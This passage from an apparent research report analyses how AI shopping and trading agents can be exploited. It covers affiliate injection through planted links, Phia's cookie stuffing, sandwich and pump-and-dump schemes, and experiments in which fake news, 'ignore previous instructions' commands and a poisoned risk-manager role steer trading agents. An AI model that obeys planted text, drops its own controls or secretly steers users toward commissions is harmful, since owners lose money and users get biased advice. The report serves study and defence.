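Phia controlled the automatic drop from its server. An internal dashboard shows that it was on from 10 December 2025 to 7 July 2026, although Edelman dates the first app version with it to 13 December. Phia turned it on for iPhones but not for desktop Chrome, where many fraud testers do all their work.

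Edelman argues in *More Phia Affiliate Misconduct* that the automatic drop, which received most of the attention, added almost no commissions. A shopper who ignored Phia's coupons usually had to close the pop-up, and since November 2025 closing it had already counted as a click. Data from a service that tracks online shopping supports this. Before that November, fewer than 10% of Phia sessions that reached a shopping cart included an affiliate click. The share then rose above 50%, at times reaching 80%, and fell below 10% again after Phia switched both features off.

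An internal chart seen by Bloomberg shows that Phia's average daily revenue dropped from about $80,000 to between $10,000 and $28,000 after it disabled the features in early July. One of the company's data scientists estimated that cookie stuffing accounted for about 51% of the value of the goods that Phia claimed to have sold in June. Phia disputes this evidence. It says that it had also switched off most of its other sources of income, and that the 51% came from a preliminary analysis whose faulty method overstated the effect.

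The two figures do not match closely. If cookie stuffing had brought in 51% of revenue, removing it would have left about $39,000 a day. Revenue fell further than that, which is consistent with Phia's explanation that it had switched off other things, but also with the 51% estimate being too low. Either way, a large part of Phia's income seems to have come from sales it had done nothing to generate.

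On 8 July, Phia said it had learned of the problem within the past 24 hours and blamed a software bug. Internal messages from December undermine this account. Gates had asked developers to confirm that automatic cookies were working on every site with a coupon, and wrote that "we should capture every transaction if the cookie drop was working". Phia says Gates was worried about a broken pop-up that kept users from seeing coupons. That may have been one concern, but the message is explicitly about cookies.

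Phia told Solon and colleagues in August that it had removed the features on 7 July, was reviewing every transaction, had begun to return commissions and would hire a head of compliance. Impact suspended Phia and began to reassign unpaid commissions. As of 13 August, nobody was suing Phia over the practice, according to The Fashion Law's *New Phia Allegations Put Intent at the Center of Cookie Stuffing Scrutiny* (2026). The Fashion Law stresses that the reports do not prove fraud, which requires intentional deception, but that the founders' knowledge could matter if the dispute went to court.

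Phia falls between the older schemes and the attacks on agents. Users asked an AI assistant for shopping help, and its software secretly earned money on what they bought. But no outsider planted an instruction, and the affiliate cookies did not depend on anything a language model read or wrote. Edelman and Bloomberg found that Phia falsely claimed credit for sales, but did not report that it recommended worse clothes to earn more. The case shows that protecting an assistant from outsiders is not enough if its maker has a reason to cheat.

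### When the click is real

Affiliate injection through an agent differs from the older forms in several ways:

| | Cookie stuffing | Link replacement | Failure to stand down | Affiliate injection through an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is false** | That the shopper clicked | Whose link the shopper clicked | Who brought the shopper to the shop | That the agent chose the link for the user's benefit |
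| **Who loses** | The merchant, or a publisher whose cookie disappears | The publisher, or the merchant if the link had no tag | The publisher | The merchant, a publisher, a rival seller or the user |
| **Does the purchase change?** | No | No | Seldom, though a coupon may prompt it | It can |
| **What trace remains** | A request to the tracking server without a click | The new tag, and the code that wrote it | Two affiliates' identifiers in one session | The planted text and an ordinary affiliate link |
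| **Who can detect it** | The merchant, the network or an outside tester | Anyone who inspects the links or the code | The publisher, by test purchases, or the network | Someone who can see what the agent read |

Cookie stuffing breaks the most basic rule in affiliate contracts, that a user must click the affiliate's link. An agent that recommends an attacker's link can comply with that rule, because the user reads the recommendation, deliberately clicks the link and buys the product. Every entry in the merchant's records is then accurate, and the merchant never sees the advice that misled the user.

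The merchant may not be a victim. eBay had a strong reason to pursue Hogan and Dunning, because it was paying for customers it would have had anyway. But if an agent follows a planted instruction and sends a user to a bank the user would never have considered, the bank pays a commission and gains a real customer, so from its point of view the affiliate has done the job. The losers are the user, who may have got a worse account, and a rival bank that doesn't know it was in contention, and neither can look up the commission.

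If the attacker changes only the link, the same people lose money as in the older schemes, and some of the older detection methods still work. A publisher can make two identical purchases through an agent, one with a suspicious skill installed and one without, as the creators' expert did with Honey. The comparison is less reliable with an agent, which can choose different links on two runs of the same task. The tester would need to repeat each purchase several times.

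The written instruction is easier to understand than the code of a browser extension, which developers usually compress, removing the function names. Edelman had to work through such code to find Phia's click on exit, whereas money-radar's rule about tracked links was in plain Chinese. But the decisive part may be on a server that the operator can change at any time, as it was with Phia's automatic drop and money-radar's product list. Instructions on a web page may also be gone by the time somebody looks for them.

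Affiliates can also obscure the affiliate identifier, which might otherwise be a more lasting clue because the money has to reach somebody. In October 2026, Edelman examined 12,656 coupons in CNET Shopping, a price-comparison extension, and found that 28% sent the shopper through at least five other addresses before the merchant's. One link to the clothing shop Tillys passed through eight intermediaries, and nothing that reached the shop disclosed the full chain. A merchant that received a sale from an agent through such a chain would be unlikely to discover which skill or web page had supplied the link.

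### Claiming a sale or changing it

In Edelman's example, if 20% of users click when a plugin invites them to, a plugin that fakes the click for everyone gets five times as many chances to earn a commission, at no extra cost.

The illustration below extends that example with invented numbers. A thousand shoppers are each about to spend $100 at a shop that pays a 5% commission. A dishonest agent could also send some of them to another shop, where a similar product costs $100 but the commission is 20%. That rate is well below the 40% that the creators suing PayPal give as the upper end of commissions.

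| What the plugin or agent does | Calculation | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Claims only the sales where the shopper clicked | 200 × $5 | $1,000 |
| Fakes a click for every shopper | 1,000 × $5 | $5,000 |
| Sends 200 shoppers to the other shop and claims nothing else | 200 × $20 | $4,000 |
| Sends 200 shoppers to the other shop and fakes a click for the rest | 200 × $20 + 800 × $5 | $8,000 |

Faking clicks is safer for the fraudster because it does not depend on persuading anyone, but it can earn at most $5,000 here, when the plugin has claimed every sale. A fraudster who can change the purchase could earn more, up to $20,000 in commissions if the agent redirected all thousand shoppers.

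The harm is also different. When the plugin fakes clicks, the shop loses $4,000 it should have kept or paid to other affiliates, and the shoppers lose nothing. When the agent redirects 200 people, the original shop loses $20,000 in sales, and those people receive a product the agent picked for its commission. They paid the same price, so they might notice only if the product is clearly worse.

The illustration assumes that an attacker can redirect 200 of 1,000 shoppers. The laboratory results for planted reviews suggest that this might be possible with some agents. But an agent with a strong model could refuse nearly every time, and shoppers who approve each purchase could reject the substitute. Returns would reduce the income further.

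### Where lawful commission ends

Earning a commission on advice is legal and common. Affiliate contracts limit how an affiliate may earn one, mainly to protect merchants and other affiliates. CJ (formerly Commission Junction) bans software that forces clicks or takes over a transaction that might otherwise have earned another affiliate a commission. Rakuten requires "a voluntary click from the user" and forbids automatic redirects, even for users who have asked to always receive rewards.

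Read literally, Rakuten's rule would exclude an agent that opens an affiliate link and buys something on its own, even if its user had given it general permission to shop. Rakuten wrote the rule for browser extensions, so it is unclear how it would apply the rule to an agent. The rule clearly allows a link that the agent only recommends and the user clicks.

A user's consent does not excuse a breach of these contracts. Kudos, a cashback extension, had a setting called "Auto-activate Boost", which treated almost any click in its pop-up, even on "Dismiss", as a click on its affiliate link. The setting was on by default until 17 July 2026, eight days after Edelman exposed Phia. Edelman argues that users could not authorise these clicks, because users are not parties to the contracts and the rules do not exist for their benefit. Kudos removed the feature in October, on the day Edelman published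 these findings.

Disclosure rules protect the person who receives the advice. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides call for anyone who recommends a product to clearly disclose any financial link to the seller that the audience would not expect. Even when there is a notice, users may not see it. CNET Shopping's notice that it might earn a commission appeared only when the user moved the mouse over the pop-up, in small grey letters on a grey background, and Edelman overlooked it the first few times.

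An affiliate can therefore satisfy one set of rules and break the other. A plugin that discloses its commission and then fakes the click cheats the merchant without hiding the commission from the user. An agent that presents a tracked link as neutral advice misleads the user, even though the merchant may receive a valid click.

The companies behind AI assistants can earn money on purchases openly. When OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it announced that merchants would pay a fee on each completed purchase and that the fee would not influence which products ChatGPT showed. Users knew who was being paid, though they had to trust OpenAI that the ranking was independent. With a planted affiliate link, users don't know that someone is earning a commission, so they have no reason to ask whether it influenced the recommendation.

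## How can someone profit from trades that a compromised agent makes?

An affiliate earns only what a merchant has agreed to pay, whereas someone who profits from an agent's trades gets the money from the agent's owner or from other people who buy at a higher price. The basic method is to buy before they do and sell once their purchases have raised the price. Four long-established schemes use this method, and each would require an attacker to know or control something different.

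### Four schemes

An attacker can front-run an agent without influencing it, but has to know which asset it will buy, roughly how much and when. The supplier of a price-quoting tool can see what the agent is considering. If an agent invests its owner's savings at nine every Monday, anyone who notices the pattern can buy the same asset a minute earlier.

A sandwich attack is a fast form of front-running, in which the attacker buys just before a victim's trade and sells just after it. The attacker must see or guess a blockchain transaction that the agent has sent but the network has not yet executed, and get one trade executed on each side of it. Traders usually set a slippage tolerance, which cancels the trade if the price worsens by more than a chosen amount. *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (2022) gives an example with a 1% tolerance, in which a bot spends 0.529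 tokens to push the price exactly to the victim's limit and makes a profit of 0.106, or 20%. The bot earns more when the victim's trade is larger or the tolerance is looser.

In scalping, the attacker buys an asset, gets agents to recommend or buy it, and then sells it to meet the resulting demand. The attacker needs a way to influence the agents, such as a skill, a planted review or a false memory, but doesn't need to know about anyone's orders, because the attacker buys before those orders exist.

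Pump-and-dump promoters attract buyers with false claims or staged trading. Compromised agents could be the buyers who lose money, or their purchases could be the staged trading that attracts human buyers. The scheme overlaps with scalping, but it depends on deceiving people, whereas a scalper may sincerely believe the advice they give.

| Scheme | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control | Who pays |
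|---|---|---|---|
| Front-running | An order the agent will soon place | Only the attacker's own trades | The agent's owner |
| Sandwich attack | A pending transaction, and ideally its slippage tolerance | The order in which trades execute | The agent's owner |
| Scalping | When the advice will reach the agents | What the agents recommend or buy | Whoever follows the advice |
| Pump-and-dump | Roughly when buyers will arrive | A cheap holding and a convincing crowd | The later buyers |

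### What an early purchase earns

Many cryptocurrency tokens trade through a pool, a program that holds two currencies and exchanges one for the other. The most common rule keeps the product of the two reserves constant. A buyer who adds SOL to the pool can take out only enough tokens to keep that product the same, so each purchase makes the next one more expensive.

Suppose a pool charges no fees and holds 1,000 SOL and 1,000,000 tokens, so the product of the two amounts is one billion. An attacker buys tokens with 10 SOL. Agents then buy with 94 SOL, the size of a full letssendit fundraise, and the attacker sells.

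| Step | SOL in the pool | Tokens in the pool | What the trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | |
| Attacker buys with 10 SOL | 1,010 | 990,099 | 9,901 tokens |
| Agents buy with 94 SOL | 1,104 | 905,797 | 84,302 tokens |
| Attacker sells 9,901 tokens | 1,092.06 | 915,698 | 11.94 SOL |

The attacker gains 1.94 SOL, or 19%. The agents receive 1.9% fewer tokens than the 85,923 they would have received without the attacker. If they sold everything immediately, they would get back 92.06 of their 94 SOL, a loss equal to the attacker's gain.

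The return depends mainly on the size of the agents' purchase relative to the pool. If the pool holds *x* SOL and the agents spend *v*, an attacker who buys a very small amount earns a return of (1 + *v*/*x*)² − 1, which is 19.7% here. The attacker in the example earns slightly less because buying 10 SOL's worth of tokens raises the price a little and selling them lowers it again.

If the agents spend 9.4 SOL instead of 94, the attacker's gain falls to 0.19 SOL, or 1.9%. If they spend nothing, the attacker just gets the 10 SOL back. A fee of 1.25% on each trade would turn both cases into losses. The agents would then have to spend about 13 SOL for the attacker to break even, though a purchase of 94 SOL would still leave a gain of 16%.

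If the attacker spends 100 SOL, the gain before fees rises to 16.9 SOL, but the agents get 17% fewer tokens. A slippage tolerance of 1% would cancel their purchase both in this case and in the original example. To stay within that tolerance, the attacker could spend at most about 5.3 SOL and would gain about 1 SOL.

### Why thinly traded tokens are the likelier target

The bonding curve on pump.fun, the platform where SENDIT launched, is the same kind of pool with very little in it. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) reports that each curve starts with 1.073 billion tokens and 30 SOL. The 30 SOL and some of the tokens are virtual, meaning they count in the price formula but nobody can withdraw them. The platform charges 1.25% per trade. Once buyers have added 85 real SOL, the token "graduates" to an ordinary pool.

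The price on such a curve rises with the square of the SOL in the formula, as *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) derives. Between the start, at 30 SOL, and graduation, at 115, it therefore rises almost fifteenfold. The same trades have very different effects on a new curve and in the larger pool. In this comparison, the attacker again spends 10 SOL, but the agents spend 47, because 94 would take the token past graduation:

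| | Pool with 1,000 SOL | New pump.fun curve |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets back | 10.95 SOL | 36.57 SOL |
| Attacker's gain, before fees | 9.5% | 266% |
| Reduction in the agents' tokens | 1.9% | 34% |
| Agents' loss if they sell at once | 2% | 57% |

In a pool of 100,000 SOL, a purchase of 47 SOL would give the attacker a return of about 0.1%, which fees would wipe out. An attacker with a few dozen agents therefore has little reason to target a widely traded asset. *A Sea of Coins* (Naviglio, Tarantelli and Lillo, 2025) found the same pattern on Uniswap V2, an exchange built from such pools. Sandwich attacks are more profitable in pools with little money, which helps explain why these attacks are so common among new tokens.

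Thin markets also limit total profit, because nobody can take out more than others put in. *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (Gafarov, 2026) recorded 200,443 launches on pump.fun over 88 hours in September 2026. Among launches with complete records, 53% never had more than 1 SOL in their bonding curve. Gafarov describes early profit on a curve as a transfer from later buyers to earlier ones. Wallets in coordinated groups bought earlier and took out more cash than similarly active wallets, while late buyers as a whole lost money.

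Copying the early groups didn't work either. Gafarov simulated a trader who bought at the first sign of a group, and all 32 versions of this strategy lost money. An agent told to follow the "smart money" into new tokens would probably do no better.

An attacker who launches a token usually has to supply its early buyers. *Serial Rug-Pull-Like Exits on Pump.fun* (2026) simulates a team that launches a token, gives 1 to 3 SOL to each of many wallets it controls, buys early through them and later sells to strangers. The parameters do not come from market data, so the results cannot predict real profits, but the simulation shows what such a team has to risk. If nobody else buys, the team has only traded with itself and paid the fees. An attacker who controls other people's agents could make the early purchases with those people's money instead.

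### From brokers to bots

FINRA wrote Rule 5270 for brokers because they learn of large orders before other traders do. A broker can break the rule knowing only some of an order's terms, if the client has settled the important ones or is about to. The information stays non-public until the whole order is complete and reported. The rule still applies to a large order split into small pieces if the whole could move the market. A firm may trade for itself while it fills a client's order, but it must minimise the harm to the client and obtain consent. FINRA accepts silence as consent only if a letter has clearly disclosed the terms.

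FindKnowDo's *FINRA Suspends Broker for Sharing Block Trade Information* describes a broker who told some customers about upcoming block trades. The customers placed 111 orders ahead of those trades, and the broker earned $127,549 in commissions on them. In 35 instances, other clients got worse prices, which cost them about $71,000 in total. The broker accepted an 18-month suspension and a $7,500 fine, and had to give up the commissions. An agent that reveals its owner's next purchase to a tool supplier causes the same kind of leak. But FINRA's rule covers only its member firms and the people who work with them, so it normally doesn't apply to a stranger who publishes a skill or a price tool.

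*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) showed that front-running also happens on blockchains, whose designers had hoped that trading without a broker would be fairer. Transactions on Ethereum waited in public view before a miner put them into a block, and miners generally preferred those that paid higher fees. Bots watched the queue for profitable trades and outbid one another for an earlier place. In one contest, two bots made four bids in 1.7 seconds. Miners could also choose the order themselves, and Daian and colleagues called the profit available to them "miner extractable value".

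Networks have since introduced ways to hide pending trades, with mixed results. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) looked for sandwich attacks on trades that had some protection of this kind, on six blockchains between July 2023 and June 2026. They found 28.0 million on Solana, where 8,631 bots made a net profit of $345 million, or about $12 per attack. About 36% of the Solana sandwiches enclosed more than one trade, so it is often unclear which trader the bot was targeting.

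Solana has no public queue of pending trades, so the attackers must have got their information some other way. Up to the end of 2024, the evidence pointed to some validators, the computers that put transactions into blocks. From 2025, it pointed more to particular applications, the layer that includes wallets and trading bots. An AI agent would submit its trades through this kind of software. On another network, Base, some attackers didn't need to see pending trades because their victims behaved so predictably.

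Mao and colleagues consider agents especially exposed to sandwich attacks because they may lack the monitoring and evasive abilities of specialised bots. That is plausible, but figures from Heimbach and colleagues cannot confirm it because they do not separate agents' trades from other trades.

### The newsletter that bought first

The main U.S. precedent on scalping is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). The company mailed a monthly investment report to about 5,000 paying subscribers. Six times in 1960, it bought a stock shortly before recommending it as a long-term investment. The price rose within days, and the company sold at a profit without telling its subscribers.

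The lower courts refused to order disclosure because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had not proved that the company intended to harm anyone or that subscribers had lost money. The Supreme Court reversed. An adviser who secretly trades on the effect of a recommendation may choose a share because its price will jump for a few days, not because it is a good investment. Clients must be able to judge whether the adviser is serving "two masters". The company argued that its advice was honest, but the Court held that this did not excuse the secrecy. The SEC was seeking only a disclosure order, and the Court noted that other considerations might apply in a criminal case.

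Similarly, FINRA Rule 5280 prohibits a brokerage firm from adjusting its own holdings of a security because it knows the content or timing of an unpublished research report.

The Court also cited *Ridgely v. Keene*, a 1909 New York case about a newsletter publisher who secretly took money to get clients to buy a particular stock. The New York court called the arrangement "a palpable fraud" even though the publisher claimed to have believed in the advice. An attacker who plants a stock tip in an agent's memory would be doing much the same thing, except that the newsletter's clients knew who was advising them.

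It is less certain that the publisher of a skill counts as an investment adviser. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court exempted genuine publications that give impersonal advice. A skill's file is the same for every user, but an agent applies it to one person's savings and goals, which looks much more like personal advice. The exemption also requires disinterested commentary, so a publisher who secretly held the recommended token would have trouble qualifying.

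### Laws against manipulation

Unlike the rules for brokers and advisers, the federal ban on manipulating securities prices applies to anyone. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits a series of trades that raises a security's price, or makes trading look active, for the purpose of getting others to buy. That describes a pump-and-dump with staged demand. The prosecution or regulator has to prove the purpose, because buying a lot of a security is not a crime by itself.

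Meme tokens may fall outside these laws. In February 2025, SEC staff took the view that typical meme coins are not securities, so federal securities laws do not protect their buyers. The staff added that other federal and state laws against fraud could still apply. Tokens may also count as commodities, and a separate federal law bans manipulation and fraud in commodity trading.

Avraham Eisenberg's case shows how difficult such prosecutions can be. In 2022, Eisenberg drove up the price of a token on Mango Markets, a trading platform on Solana, and used the inflated holdings to withdraw about $110 million. A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, the judge threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district. The judge also acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, finding too little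 evidence of a false statement to the platform.

An attacker who writes "independent analysts expect this token to double" on a page meant for agents has made a false statement, which would remove one of the prosecution's problems in Eisenberg's case. A defendant might still argue that only a program read it. The better answer is probably that the attacker lied to get money from the agent's owner, who relied on the agent to read for them.

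### Causing the order

An attacker who causes an order can choose the token, the timing and perhaps the amount, whereas a front-runner who only foresees an order has to accept the victim's choices. The attacker could pick a new bonding curve with almost no SOL in it and instruct the agent to set a slippage tolerance of 50% so that the trade doesn't fail.

The owner is also harmed more when the attacker causes the purchase. In ordinary front-running, the owner gets an asset they wanted at a slightly worse price, as in the example where the agents received 1.9% fewer tokens. When the attacker causes the purchase, the owner gets an asset they never wanted and may not be able to sell. Naviglio and colleagues classified about 88% of the tokens launched on Uniswap V2 in late 2024 as honeypots, which people can buy but not sell. An attacker who gets agents to buy such a token doesn't need to rush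 to sell first, because the agents can't sell.

An attacker who causes the agent's order also doesn't need to act quickly. A sandwich bot has to act within seconds, which leaves a recognisable pattern. Heimbach and colleagues looked for purchases and sales close together in the chain, and kept only bots with at least 100 such attacks. Their data would not include someone who bought a token on Monday and on Wednesday published a malicious skill that makes agents buy it. That person's transactions would look like those of a lucky investor, and the evidence of manipulation would be in the text the agents read.

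The legal problem also changes if the attacker invented the plan. Front-running rules punish the misuse of someone else's plans. An attacker who trades ahead of their own plan has no confidential order to misuse, so the trade is not front-running. The case is then based on the deception that produced the order, which makes it closer to scalping or a pump-and-dump.

The attacker has to make this work on enough agents at about the same time. Mao and colleagues describe a possible shortcut that they call adversarial herding. Many agents run on similar models, so one fake news story might make them all buy together. Each purchase could be within its owner's limits even if together they raised the price sharply. This remains conjecture, and an attacker who relied on it would be betting money on how the agents react.

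### What kind of scheme was letssendit?

Unit 42 uses two names for the alleged letssendit scheme, "front-running" and "pump-and-dump", which describe different wrongs with different victims.

| Scheme | What the operator would have had to do | Does Unit 42 allege it? |
|---|---|---|
| Front-running | Buy privately, knowing that the agents' money was about to buy | Only in part |
| Sandwich attack | Buy just before the agents' purchase and sell just after it | No |
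| Scalping | Buy SENDIT, then get agents to recommend or buy it | No |
| Pump-and-dump | Use the agents' activity to attract outside buyers, then sell to them | Yes |

A pump-and-dump fits the allegation best. Unit 42 writes that the operator sold "at the expense of secondary market buyers", meaning outsiders who bought after the launch.

The front-running label is mistaken. It rests on a claim that the operator "would front-run the distribution" by buying before allocating tokens to the agents, but handing out tokens is not a market order and does not move the price. If the operator bought with the agents' money and kept the cheapest tokens, that would be a serious breach of trust. The closest parallel is a broker who fills a group order and assigns the best-priced shares to a private account.

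The operator could have front-run the agents by buying tokens privately just before their money went in, which could have been very profitable even without outside buyers. Suppose the operator had spent 2 SOL on a new pump.fun curve and the fundraise had then bought the rest of the tokens on it. The rest would have cost 83 SOL before fees, less than the 94 SOL in a full fundraise. The token would have graduated to a new trading pool at once, whereas only about 0.63% of the tokens studied by Marino and colleagues ever graduated. The operator could then have sold the private tokens in that pool for about 20.8 SOL, roughly ten times the original stake.

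The promised vesting would have made this worse by keeping the agents from selling at the same time. Nothing published shows that this happened, and the instructions don't specify how much of a fundraise goes into buying tokens.

Blockchain records could show whether the operator front-ran the agents, but a pump-and-dump also depends on what the operator intended outsiders to believe. Gafarov refuses to label any of the wallet groups on pump.fun manipulative because transaction data do not reveal intent. Until someone publishes the transactions, "alleged pump-and-dump" is the most accurate description of letssendit.

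### Who might be liable?

The attacker is the obvious defendant in all four schemes if the evidence shows deception. Wire fraud, the charge against the eBay affiliates Hogan and Dunning, does not depend on whether a token is a security. Finding the person behind a wallet address is the practical difficulty. Sandwich bots are a harder case because their operators often deceive nobody and only react to trades they can see. Daian and colleagues point out that reacting quickly to public information is legal in ordinary markets, though people sometimes call it front-running too.

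The agent's owner is usually the victim, but may still be stuck with the trade because the agent used access the owner had given it and a completed blockchain transaction generally cannot be reversed. An owner who didn't know about the scheme would lack the purpose that manipulation laws require. That defence would be weak for someone who joined a pool knowing that its organisers wanted to fake demand. Someone who runs an agent for clients also has duties to them, and may have to explain why the agent was reading trading advice from strangers.

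A claim against a developer would probably rest on negligence or broken promises about security, and the first dispute would be over which developer was responsible. Mao and colleagues describe responsibility as spread among the model's provider, the maker of the agent framework, the tool's supplier and whoever deployed the agent. They warn that attackers can exploit this, and that it leaves none of them with enough reason to pay for thorough security. If a malicious skill caused the loss, the model may have worked as designed, which would make a claim against its provider harder than one against a marketplace that had approved the skill.

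A broker does not front-run anyone merely by carrying out an order from a customer's compromised agent. It becomes liable if its staff trade ahead of the order or tip off others, just as it would if a person had placed the order. A broker that offers its own AI adviser is more exposed to liability, because customers can reasonably expect it to supervise the advice. If an outsider planted the recommendation and the broker didn't trade on it, the *Capital Gains* decision would be a weak precedent, because it concerned an adviser's own secret trading. The customer would have to argue that the broker had failed to protect its AI adviser from tampering.

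## How easily are trading agents steered?

Scalping and pump-and-dump schemes need agents that buy or sell when the attacker wants them to. Researchers have found many ways to do this in tests, some of which need only a fake headline. But a changed decision does not always cost the agent's owner money, and even when it does, the attacker does not necessarily profit.

### Agents with brokerage accounts

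In 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect other companies' AI agents to their brokerage accounts through the Model Context Protocol. Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). By September, Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 such accounts, a figure cited in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

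An SEC rule makes brokers with direct market access block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits. This can stop an agent from spending money its owner doesn't have, but it does little to stop the agent from putting all of the owner's cash into the wrong share, because that is a valid order within the limit. The owner's protection therefore depends largely on how much money they let the agent use and whether it must ask before it trades.

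The software behind an agent could add tighter limits, but published designs rarely do. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems, seven of which had public code. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss or a maximum position outside the language model, so neither limit would reliably constrain the agent if the model were deceived. None can place real orders either, so anyone who connected one to a broker would have to write that code and could add limits then.

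### A headline that anyone could post

The weakest attacker in these studies can only publish text. Wang and Saxena built a simple agent on GPT-4o-mini for *Fake News, Real Crashes*. It received a stock's recent prices, some technical indicators and the day's news, and responded with an order to buy, sell or hold. They recorded its decisions on 15 US stocks, then added a fake news item and asked again. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares.

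False information changed the trading agent's decision in 62% of 3,750 runs, whereas commands such as "ignore previous instructions" changed it in 14% of 3,000. Excluding commands that targeted tools the agent didn't have, the rate for commands was 16%. False claims also worked better than commands in the tests of search agents. The reason is probably the same, since a trading agent is supposed to act on news.

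Two short fake reports changed the agent's decision on every share in every run. One announced a chief executive's arrest, and the other announced the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue. In a smaller test, a fake report worked just as well when it was mixed in with 240 ordinary headlines. News that named a different company changed the decision only 7% of the time, so the agent did check which company a report was about.

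Wang and Saxena conclude that the form of a fake report matters more than its content. The arrest report stopped working altogether when they removed either its source, "federal investigators", or signs of urgency such as "BREAKING". But they tested these changes on only one share, with five runs per version, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

Their other study suggests that an unsourced report can steer a trading agent. Wang and Saxena told three models released in 2026 that they held 300 shares in a company, and showed them one such report saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. The SEC's name may have given the report the authority that a source would have.

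Selling on such a report can be reasonable. Genuine news of an SEC investigation lowers a company's share price by about 6.5%, according to the estimate Wang and Saxena use, and an agent that waits for confirmation may sell too late.

The researchers also replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models always sold on the fake press release from 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. They differed on the false report of explosions at the White House that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases, while Luna almost always held its shares and usually explained that the report needed confirmation.

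Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently recognised a famous hoax from its training data, and that would not help it recognise a new one.

Labelling can also make a model look safer than it is. In most of their news experiments, Wang and Saxena put the fake item at the end of the news under a label that marked it as adversarial. They then gave four models the same items as ordinary headlines at the top:

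| Model | Decision changed, labelled item | Decision changed, ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

These 12 event reports had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so the rates are higher than typical fake news would achieve. Still, a company that tested only with labelled items would have concluded that Claude was immune.

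The changed decisions did not reliably cost the owner money, because the attacker controlled whether the agent bought or sold but not how prices then moved. Wang and Saxena ran the agent on six stocks over two months of past prices, with $10,000 of its owner's money and $10,000 borrowed. When they fed it false good news throughout, it ended with an average of $1,309 more than without the attack, mostly because one stock rose sharply. Constant false bad news cost it $309 on average.

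### One bad source or one compromised team member

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. Analysts summarise news, social media and prices, researchers argue for and against buying, a trader proposes an order, and a risk manager approves or changes it. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacked one role at a time in such a system, which ran on GPT-4.1 and made daily decisions on Bitcoin and four large US technology-related shares for the first three months of 2026.

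The attacker wanted a particular decision, either buy or sell, and the researchers counted only days when the system would otherwise have decided differently. They also calculated how much changing one day's decision altered the final value of a $100,000 portfolio:

| Role attacked | What the attacker did | Success when aiming for "sell" | Success when aiming for "buy" | Average effect per attempt |
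|---|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | Replaced a tenth of the articles with false ones | 22% | 19% | +$4 |
| Social media analyst | Added commands to a tenth of the posts | 30% | 24% | −$30 |
| Researcher | Made it argue for the attacker's choice | 42% | 53% | −$60 |
| Trader | Reversed its objective | 18% | 14% | +$40 |
| Risk manager | Told it to suspend its controls and follow the attacker | 96% | 99% | −$43 |

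Anyone who can publish online could attempt the first two attacks, but the other three require access to the text that agents inside the system receive. The risk manager was such a valuable target because it made the final decision and nothing checked its answer.

Even the most expensive attack cost the owner an average of $60, or 0.06% of the portfolio. Many of the changed decisions had no further effect. For example, an attack that turns "hold" into "sell" for Tesla succeeds by the researchers' definition even if the system has no Tesla shares to sell and cannot bet on a fall. The typical successful attack on the risk manager had no effect on the portfolio.

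Repeated attacks did more damage. In a separate test, three analysts voted on each decision. Without an attack, this arrangement beat holding the same assets by 12.3 percentage points over the three months. A steady supply of false news or poisoned posts in favour of buying eliminated almost all of that advantage. These figures exclude trading costs.

Voting protected the system only when the honest analysts agreed. When the attacker controlled the news, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time if the goal was a sale, but 44% of the time if the goal was a purchase, because one of the other analysts often already favoured buying and the attacker needed only one more vote.

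In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) varied the share of an agent's reading that an attacker had written. Their system traded Apple shares in November 2021, using GPT-4o-mini and real social media posts from that time. Its return for the month fell by 0.6 percentage points when 15% of the posts it read were invented bad news, and by 4.4 points when 75% were. Random posts, some positive and some negative, slightly raised the return.

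Apple's shares rose by about 10% that month, so an agent that acted on the bad news missed a gain. In a falling market, the same posts might have saved its owner money. The researchers also guaranteed that the agent would read the false posts. A real attacker would have to get them past whatever selects what the agent reads, and few people could write three-quarters of what it sees about Apple.

In this experiment, a single agent lost 5 to 6 points at every level of poisoning, while a team with one coordinator looking for reasons to buy and another looking for reasons to sell lost at most 1.3. But adding agents does not always help. When Wang and Saxena tried several arrangements, fake news changed 75% of a single agent's decisions and 74% of those made after a debate between three analysts. It changed only 9% when a separate agent compared the analysts' independent reports before the trader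 saw them.

In the debate, the analysts' exchange made the false story look like a consensus. The comparison step worked because it weighed the story against the other evidence and gave the trader a cautious summary. However, all three analysts read the same news, so this was not independent confirmation.

### False prices and false holdings

An attacker who supplies an agent's tools, or breaks into its files, can falsify more than the news. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) interfered with one part of a trading agent at a time. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded shares in about 100 large US companies over one October, again at past prices and without fees. One type of agent chose its tools and steps as it went, while the other followed a fixed procedure.

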